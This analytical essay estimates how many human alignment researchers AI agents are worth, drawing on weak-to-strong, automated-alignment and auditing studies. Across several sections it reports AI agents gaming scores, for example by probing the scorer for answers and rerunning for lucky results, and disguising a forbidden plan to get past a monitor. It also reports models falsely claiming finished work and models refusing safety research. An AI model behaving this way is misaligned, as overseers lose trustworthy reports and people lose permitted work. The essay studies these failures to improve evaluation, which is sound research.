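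Some evidence suggests that the ratio has been stable as agents take on longer tasks. The LessWrong post *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting more expensive* estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost, a ratio of about 33, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. Ord, a philosopher, has raised the opposite possibility, that agents' costs could grow faster than their time horizons and make the best agents less competitive with people. Either way, agents complete tasks at their 50% horizon only half the time, and the ratio does not include the cost of finishing the other half, which the agent may be unable to do at any price.

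A cost ratio of 33 means that a dollar spent on the agent replaces $33 of human labor on that task at that score. It doesn't make the agent equivalent to 33 researchers, because the equivalent number of researchers depends on how many such tasks there are and how much the laboratory spends on them.

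## Alignment tasks that can be scored

The number of human alignment researchers a laboratory's agents are equivalent to depends partly on how much of alignment research the agents can do. So far, agents have succeeded most clearly on tasks with a score, which resemble engineering.

| Task | What the agent produces | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to behave better | A trained model | Fixed tests of the bad behavior, such as how often the model lies under pressure |
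| Building an evaluation | A test for a behavior that someone has specified | Whether the test can tell a model with the behavior from one without it |
| Reproducing a result | Code and a measurement | The published result |
| Finding a planted flaw | A description of the flaw | The description by the people who planted it |

In each case, people decide what counts as success before the agent starts, which matters a great deal for building evaluations. In 2025, Anthropic had an agent build tests for behaviors that researchers had named, and 88% of its runs produced a test that could distinguish models with the behavior from models without it. In METR's November test, described earlier, people had to judge the designs and found none of them useful.

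### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The best-documented experiment is on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. It stands in for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. The strong model might copy the weaker model's mistakes, or it might use the labels as hints and outperform the weaker model.

The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. If the weak teacher's accuracy is w, the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels is c, and its accuracy after training on the teacher's labels is s, then

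PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The two small models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They ran for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

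The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared findings and code. But each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion by the researchers, such as giving some training examples more weight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times as high as the humans, but still below 0.7. The researchers' suggestions, though only a few sentences long, therefore seem to have made a large difference.

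The winning method only partly carried over to other data. It scored 0.94 on checking answers to math problems but 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on math and reduced performance on code. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the test doesn't show how the winning method, which scored 0.97, would do on a large model.

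### Converting the 800 agent-hours

If both researchers worked eight hours on each of the seven days, the human baseline took 112 researcher-hours. The agents had the code for that baseline, so the estimate in the table covers only the additional human work needed to get from 0.23 to 0.97.

| Conversion | Calculation | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at $150 per human hour | $18,000 / $150 | 120 |
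| Score, if people kept improving at the same average rate | 112 × 0.97/0.23 − 112 | 360 |
| Running time | 9 agents, 800 hours in total | 800 |
| Score, if each doubling of human time added 0.1 | 112 × 2^7.4 − 112 | about 18,800 |
| Score, if people were stuck at 0.23 | None | No finite number |

The score-based rows use the continuous method described earlier, which estimates how long people would need to match the agents' result. The estimates range from nine weeks of one person's work to more than nine years, because the human curve has only one measured point and everything beyond it is guesswork. A few more points, such as the researchers' best score at the end of each day, would have narrowed the range a lot.

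The cost comparison requires fewer assumptions. It uses the hourly rate that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study. At that rate, the money spent on the agents would pay for about as many hours of human work as the baseline took, and the agents scored four times as high as the humans. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the humans' experiments, and including it would favor the agents even more.

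However, the two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The comparison shows that the agents beat a week of careful tuning. Two people who spent the week inventing methods might have scored well above 0.23, but nobody has tested this.

### Twenty-eight researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a broader set of problems and includes a larger human comparison. The problems were ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and leaks of private information. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and received a score on three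 to five public benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and the experimenters then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

If the 6.4 hours are wall-clock time, five agents used 32 agent-hours, at about $4 an hour for running the model. The people spent up to 240 hours on seven failures, or up to 34 hours per failure, at $150 an hour. So when the agents caught up, an agent-hour was worth roughly one researcher-hour and cost about a fortieth as much, excluding the training runs.

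But the people never saw any results and could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents learned after every attempt which benchmarks had improved. This was a severe handicap because the score was the geometric mean of the improvements. An idea that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks and did nothing on the fourth scored zero. Closing just 10% of the gap on the fourth would have raised the score to 0.48, and someone who could see the four results would know what to fix. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing a check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to catch up. Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct comparison.

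In the study's best-known result, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The comparison is easy to misread because the 20% is the average of six people's single attempts, while each agent result is the best of many. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The best of many attempts also owes part of its score to luck. Suppose 150 methods, about as many as the agents tried per failure, each had a true accuracy of 50% on a benchmark of 200 questions. If their errors were independent, the best would be expected to score about 59%. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the top methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the trained models beat the untrained ones on all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

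In a further test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This setting is much more realistic than training a small open model. But the agent was optimizing for the same automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

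### Agents that gamed the score

In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents found ways to raise the PGR that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. On the math data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest.

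Agents used one trick to extract correct answers from the scoring system. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one and submitted again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions didn't help much unless the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries that gamed the task, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system.

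Chen and colleagues took more precautions. They had agents submit a trained model rather than predictions, and a monitoring model read the agents' code before it ran. A later check flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

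The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was also a language model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested how well such monitors find cheating in the records of AI research agents, and all of them missed many cases. It also reports that the team behind PostTrainBench, a contest in training models, had to re-audit its leaderboard. Some agents had built training data around the test questions, and others had submitted a model that somebody else had trained.

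Gaming is especially harmful to a conversion based on scores, because an agent that extracts the answers and reaches a PGR of 1 would be credited with more researcher-hours than one that honestly reached 0.97.

### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can score an audit for hidden flaws if they train a flaw into the model on purpose, because they then know what the auditor should find. Anthropic first did this with four human teams, who investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. In 2025 the company gave the same challenge to agents. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

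*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each one and made ten guesses, passing if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with only ordinary chat. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

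The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaws. With the best tool, it found up to 87% of them in models that had learned the flaws from documents describing them. When models had learned from example conversations instead, the same tool gave only modest gains, which largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. A real flaw might arise in some other way, so these results may not apply to it.

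These rates are also hard to convert into researcher-hours. A person who has learned the answer can't play the same game again, and Anthropic says that recruiting enough expert auditors for reliable statistics is close to impossible. Ten guesses are also less useful in a real audit, where no one knows the answer and a person has to investigate each guess. Anthropic's agent for finding unspecified problems found seven of ten planted behaviors, but it did so by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to read.

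An agent's output also depends on how often it refuses the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four models as coding assistants on safety research and found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. A success rate from ordinary software work would not reflect those refusals.

### The work of making a problem scoreable

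Before the 800 agent-hours of the weak-to-strong experiment began, people chose the problem and built three datasets for it. They had to make sure a model couldn't solve the tasks from memory, and they removed patterns that would give the answers away, for example by balancing right and wrong programs at each level of difficulty. They tuned the baselines, built the agents' workspace through many trial runs, and checked the winning methods for tricks after the experiment. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than proposing them would have, but they don't report hours for any of this work.

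The follow-up gives enough detail for a rough estimate of one part. Before admitting a benchmark, people read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the answers were correct and that the model was showing the bad behavior rather than misunderstanding the question. Ten failures with four to six benchmarks each make 40 to 60 benchmarks, or 2,000 to 3,000 items to read. At two minutes per item, that takes 67 to 100 hours, not counting time spent on rejected benchmarks. The work can't be cut by using fewer benchmarks, because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalize.

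Whether building scoring systems cancels the savings from agents depends on how often a team can reuse them. In the invented team-week, the agents' net credit is 176 hours. If all 200 tasks share one scoring system that takes 40 hours to build, the credit falls to 136 hours, or 3.4 researchers. If every task needs its own system, and each system takes an hour to build, the team loses 24 hours by using agents.

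Some human contributions take little time but matter a lot. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) lists every human intervention while an agent spent ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition model. The list has only nine entries, including starting and stopping the project. At one point the agent ran dozens of experiments with little gain, and it recovered after people let it search the literature and changed several of its rules. Subtracting only the few hours those decisions took would greatly understate how much they contributed to the agent's results.

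People's research ideas may matter less than their scoring systems. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. But agents in both groups could draw on a survey of published methods, so even those given no starting idea had access to human ideas.

### From the score to the real problem

A high PGR is useful for alignment only if the method would also help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The benchmark differs from that problem in one way that seems especially serious. Calculating the PGR requires correct labels, and the agents could check any idea against them as often as they liked. When people supervise more capable systems, nobody has those labels, so a team with ten promising methods would have no score to show which one works. The experiment shows that agents can find a good method when they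 are told how well each attempt did. This is a good reason to credit them with hours of work on the benchmark, but a much weaker reason to credit them with the same number of hours on supervising superhuman AI.

Much of alignment can still plausibly be made scoreable. Public benchmarks already exist for many known failures, and researchers can plant flaws to create an answer key where none existed. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes treating all of alignment as a generalization problem. Any score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people want, so researchers should test a model on proxies it wasn't trained on, as well as on new examples of the old ones. Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging because gains on the agents' benchmarks carried over to unseen benchmarks and mostly to open-ended audits. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be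 used to train agents to judge work that has no clear score.

The opposing view is that this moves the difficulty into choosing the proxies. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to take over running experiments fairly soon, but says designing the measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that researchers can't safely put a very capable model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on proxies, and people may consistently misjudge what those imply. Optimizing against human judgment could make this worse, because the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

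The follow-up study has examples of what a score can miss. Every winning method passed its check on general abilities, yet the trained models' instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The check used so few questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The unseen benchmarks were also limited, because Chen and colleagues chose ones that tested the same underlying cause as the originals. A method that stops a model from lying under pressure might not stop it from lying when instructed to, and these benchmarks were not meant to test that.

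I find the case for scoring convincing for failures that people have already seen and can reproduce cheaply.

It is weaker for failures that nobody has noticed yet, which have no benchmark, and for those that appear only after days of work. The agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each took half an hour to train and was quick to score. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to try as many.

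## Open-ended alignment tasks: where each conversion fails

Even a three-day test eventually gives a result. For some alignment tasks, nobody knows what the test would be. Take these three:

| Task | A finished result | Who could tell whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which failure of future models to study | A ranked list of possible failures, with reasons | People who see the future models, and even they only in part |
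| Judging whether an argument that a model is safe holds | A verdict, with any flaws found | Other experts, who may overlook the same flaw |
| Finding a new way to supervise work people cannot check | A procedure, with reasons to expect it to work | Nobody directly, because people can test it only on work they can check |

Suppose an agent recommends studying whether future models will hide their abilities from testers. The team develops a countermeasure, and two years later the models show no sign of hiding anything. The team can't tell whether the countermeasure worked or the problem was never going to arise. It also never learns what it would have found by studying the second item on the list instead.

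A safety argument is easier to judge when someone has found a flaw in it. If the agent points out that two key experiments used the same faulty data, a colleague can confirm this by checking the data. But if the agent finds nothing wrong, its report reads the same whether the argument is sound or the agent missed a flaw.

One attempt at the third task is debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Researchers can test debate on questions they know the answers to, but its purpose is to help with questions they can't answer. Weak-to-strong supervision was also an invention of this kind. People came up with the problem and its score in 2023, and the nine agents later reached 0.97 on that existing score.

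### Research that people judge badly

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For the first kind, they check whether a number goes up. For "normal science", they check whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. For "conceptual research", they can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof will settle the question before they have to act. The categories don't depend on how inventive the work is. Carlsmith counts relativity, a huge conceptual leap, as normal science because others could check Einstein's mathematics and predictions.

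Carlsmith considers much of alignment research normal science, about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology. Experiments on AI models even have the advantage of running at computer speed. But threat models, safety arguments and new supervision schemes are largely conceptual, and people have a weak record of agreeing on conceptual questions. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so they would also disagree about whether an agent had matched the best of them. Mistakes could also do more harm. A company can repeat a failed training run after losing some time, but it might not get another chance after relying on a flawed safety argument.

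A reader replying under *Can we safely automate alignment research* on LessWrong argues that capabilities research ultimately has objective measures, such as revenue, while alignment has only fallible human judgment. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. This argument seems too strong for today's models, because users notice and complain when they misbehave. It is more convincing for failures that would first appear in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

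Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguish two kinds of "fuzzy" task. In the first, people judge reliably even though the criteria are hard to write down, as when they recognize a picture of a bus. In the second, "hard-to-supervise" tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong. More reviewers would help if their errors were random, but not if they all make the same one. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible medium that carried light, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory forced them to. Physicists could safely wait for those experiments, but in alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

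Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using a great deal of it to find out which ways of evaluating conceptual work can be trusted. He is cautiously optimistic that this can produce AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best people, without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, partly because they find that experimental work also involves judgment calls. An agent that searches for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response. A reviewer who sees only the final percentage would miss these choices.

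### What each method lacks

Calculating a *time horizon* requires a pass mark and a typical human time for every task. METR takes its human times from people who succeeded. Suppose ten skilled researchers look for a new way to supervise work they can't check. One finds something promising after a week (40 hours), and the other nine give up after a month (160 hours each). Counting only the success makes this a 40-hour task, although the group worked 1,480 hours to get it. If all ten had failed, the task would have no length. Leaving out failures may suit METR's own tasks, but failure is normal in research and is some of the best evidence of how hard a problem is. Someone would also have to decide whether "something promising" counts as a pass.

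A longer horizon would not fix this. In a note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon paper asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could complete a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR's data can't show which, because none of the tasks in its suite involved going back and forth with a person. In open-ended research, people often work out what the project is through those conversations.

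*Credited hours* depend on a success label the team can trust, and an agent's own report is a poor one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 often states easily checked guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The testers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new supervision method.

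A person's first impression isn't much better. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote a long tutorial on programming a new type of chip, with interactive figures. The tutorial's central argument was irrelevant because the company's production models worked differently, and the user then found another false claim. A "triple-check" the user requested turned up four more bugs. The model later wrongly reported that a training run had finished. The user knew the subject and could run the code. A reader without those advantages could easily have credited the agent with the full time a person would need to write such a tutorial.

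*Uplift studies* need an outcome that researchers can measure before the study ends. When the task is choosing which failure to study, the outcome is whether the choice proves useful. Suppose 30% of the research directions that teams choose without AI prove useful, compared with 45% of those they choose with it, an uplift of 1.5. A trial would need about 160 choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this uplift at the usual 5% significance level. A team that makes two such choices a year would need 160 years to make all 320. Many teams could make them sooner, but each result would still come years after the choice. By comparison, METR published the results of its second developer trial about six months after starting it.

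Surveys are faster, but there is nothing to check the answers against. Informed estimates differ widely even for a whole company's research, which includes a lot of code and is mostly easier to measure than open-ended alignment work. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at around 4x, while Redwood Research guesses about 1.55x, with 1.75x for research engineering alone. A survey about the quality of people's judgment would be even harder to interpret.

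*Production functions* need a weight for judgment, and nobody knows what it is. In Kwa's formula, the weight of coding is the share of time people spent on it before AI. By the same rule, if a team spends four hours choosing a direction and 2,000 hours following it, judgment gets a weight of 0.002. Judgment twice as good would then multiply output by 2^0.002, an increase of about 0.14%. But a team that chose useful directions twice as often would produce about twice as much useful research.

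A more realistic formula might multiply the amount of research by the share that proves useful. Kwa's basic estimate of Anthropic's uplift was 2.83. If agents made it easy to pursue weak ideas and the useful share fell from 30% to 15%, the uplift would drop to 1.42. If better advice instead raised the share to 45%, the uplift would be 4.2. In a passage Kwa quotes, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". That suggests the useful share had not changed much, but Anthropic did not publish a measurement.

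For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished having and choosing ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real bottleneck was validation, since AI can produce plenty of ideas but has trouble telling which are good. One interviewee argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ones. If so, an average over many ideas would be a poor measure of the value of an agent's judgment.

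The interviews are from August and September 2025, before most of the agents discussed here existed, but newer test results are consistent with them. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings. The model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest, where it could see its score, but it was still below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgment. One test involved conducting open-ended research and writing a report, and the other was based on conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also suspects that real AI research depends more on foresight, and on creating one's own sources of feedback, than its tests do.

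*Token counts* don't measure the quality of the thinking. High-level planning was a minimal fraction of the tokens OpenAI's agents generated, and OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The small share alone doesn't prove that agents contribute little to planning, because valuable advice can be short. "Study the second failure instead of the first" is only eight words long, and converting tokens to researchers would give it less credit than a long, useless report, even if it were excellent advice.

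Running time has the same defect. After Mythos Preview had finished optimizing a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It described this in its notes as "pure grind". Every run added to the agent's tokens and running time, so either conversion would have counted it as labor.

### The cost of errors that reviewers miss

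Suppose 50 of the invented team's 200 tasks are open-ended and agents appear to succeed at 46% of them, as they do on the rest. The team accepts 23 open-ended results that it can't confirm. If it doesn't count them, it is left with 69 successes on the other 150 tasks, worth 207 hours. It still spends 100 hours on supervision, so the net credit falls from 176 hours to 107, or 2.7 researchers.

A wrong result can be worse than no result, because colleagues build on it. If all 23 are wrong and each takes five hours to undo, the repairs total 115 hours and the net credit is about zero.

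| The 23 accepted open-ended results | Net credit | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 176 hours | 4.4 |
| No credit, no harm | 107 hours | 2.7 |
| 9 right, 14 wrong, 5 hours to undo each error | 64 hours | 1.6 |
| All wrong, 5 hours to undo each | −8 hours | About 0 |
| 19 right, 4 wrong, 40 hours to undo each error | 4 hours | About 0 |

The third row shows how a fairly careful team could accept so many errors. Suppose agents get only 10 of the 50 tasks right. Reviewers accept 9 of those, along with 14 of the 40 wrong results. They catch about two thirds of the errors, but more than half of the results they accept are wrong. The recorded success rate is still 23 out of 50, or 46%. In the last row, only four results are wrong, but each takes a full week to undo, perhaps because someone spent that week on a study based on it.

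The team spends time on repairs only when somebody notices an error. If nobody does, it calculates a net credit of 176 hours, or 4.4 researchers, so worse reviewers make the agents appear to supply more labor. More careful review would help, but spending two hours instead of half an hour on each of the 50 open-ended tasks would take another 75 hours and cut the net credit to 101 hours, even if every accepted result were right.

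Chan and colleagues note that little is known about how often AI errors escape human review. They suggest that companies check how well past reviews worked, though they consider this one of the most laborious measurements they propose. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than people's, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that agents make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make or look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. Reviewers may also have to hurry, because agents produce so much more work than people.

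Combining results is another source of error. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking a model is as likely as not to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. She then reads ten papers by agents. If the papers were independent, each would halve the odds of scheming, and together they would cut the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and provide no evidence if that theory is wrong. If there is still a 10% chance that it is wrong, the probability of scheming is about 5%, some 50 times higher. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if every paper were correct given its assumptions.

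This also limits how many researchers a group of agents can replace as judges. If n reviewers are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging their verdicts is as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. With r = 0.3, ten reviewers are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. Human experts also share assumptions, so their r is above zero too. Copies of one model share training data and weights, which probably makes theirs higher. A hundred agents might do a hundred researchers' worth of coding while contributing the judgment of only two or three.

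### Substitutes for a score

AI has recently solved open problems in mathematics, which is good evidence that agents can do more than carry out other people's ideas. Mathematicians had failed to solve those problems, so the proofs probably needed ideas that people had missed. An agent that can find such ideas might also find a new way to supervise AI.

Anyone with enough skill, and sometimes a computer, can check a proof step by step without trusting the author or knowing how the author came up with it. Carlsmith classes mathematics as normal science for this reason. To prove that a model is safe, someone would first have to state precisely what "safe" means for that model, and no proof can show that the statement includes everything people care about. Even a correct proof of a famous open problem has no obvious value in researcher-hours, because no person has ever finished the task.

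Software security shows a similar pattern. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that vulnerability reports rose sharply in 2026 across several large projects and databases. On cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs, most of the additional reports credited AI. Developers can often confirm a reported vulnerability by reproducing it. The acceleration was generally smaller for more severe vulnerabilities, so a simple count would overstate the gain.

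When research is harder to prove or reproduce, testers can try the model on finished projects it hasn't seen. In one test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, build and test those four. The model missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers warned that this project was unusually easy to verify.

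Anthropic has a similar test for engineering, called CoBench. A model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at some past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that. Bowkis and colleagues propose extending this approach to whole research projects, including meeting notes and drafts, to see how well an agent continues the work compared with people.

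The same approach could test an agent's choice of which failure to study. Testers could give it only what researchers knew at a past date and compare its ranking with the failures that later appeared. For a new model, though, the date would have to be recent, since its training data covers everything earlier. The historical record also favors directions that people pursued, so an agent would get no credit for recommending a better one that everyone had ignored.

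Forecasting avoids the problem of old training data because nobody knows the answers yet. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts. Forecasting accuracy can also be converted into human working time. If people who spend an hour on each pair of ideas pick the better one 60% of the time, and people who spend a day get 65%, an agent that gets 65% has done the equivalent of a day of human work per pair.

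This gives a number for one part of judgment, but the number depends on the quality of the benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that predicting the results of existing honesty tests is a different skill from designing a test that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests are poor, an agent could predict their results perfectly and still be a poor guide to honesty.

Experts can also grade open-ended work directly. To convert the grades into hours, a team could mix agents' reports with reports by people who recorded their time, remove the names and ask experts to rank them all. If an agent's safety review ranks level with reviews that took people 20 hours, the team would credit the agent with 20 hours. For questions on which experts largely agree, this seems the most practical substitute. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*,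 GPT-5.2 solved 77% of FrontierScience's olympiad-style problems in December 2025 but only 25% of its open-ended research tasks. The scores are out of date, but they show that evaluators can at least try to measure open-ended scientific work separately.

Blind grading removes favoritism toward people or agents if the graders can't guess the author from the style, but it doesn't remove mistakes that all the graders make. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well people handle work beyond their expertise by using tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't. The non-specialist stands in for a future researcher supervising a more capable AI, and the specialist supplies the answer. Carlsmith suggests a similar experiment in which physicists who don't know string theory use AI to try to reproduce recent string-theory results. A method that helps them might also help with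 work that no specialist understands, but the experiment can't confirm that.

For safety arguments, Carlsmith's suggestion of planting subtle mistakes may be more useful, because it measures what reviewers miss. Suppose a colleague hides ten flaws in the agents' reports, and reviewers catch six of them along with nine genuine flaws. If the genuine flaws are as easy to catch as the planted ones, there were about 15 genuine flaws and the reviewers missed six. But six is best treated as a minimum, because a person's planted flaws will tend to resemble human mistakes, while agents trained to satisfy reviewers will tend to leave the kind that reviewers overlook. Bowkis and colleagues would have an agent hide the flaws and let the reviewers use agents to look for them, which is probably more realistic.
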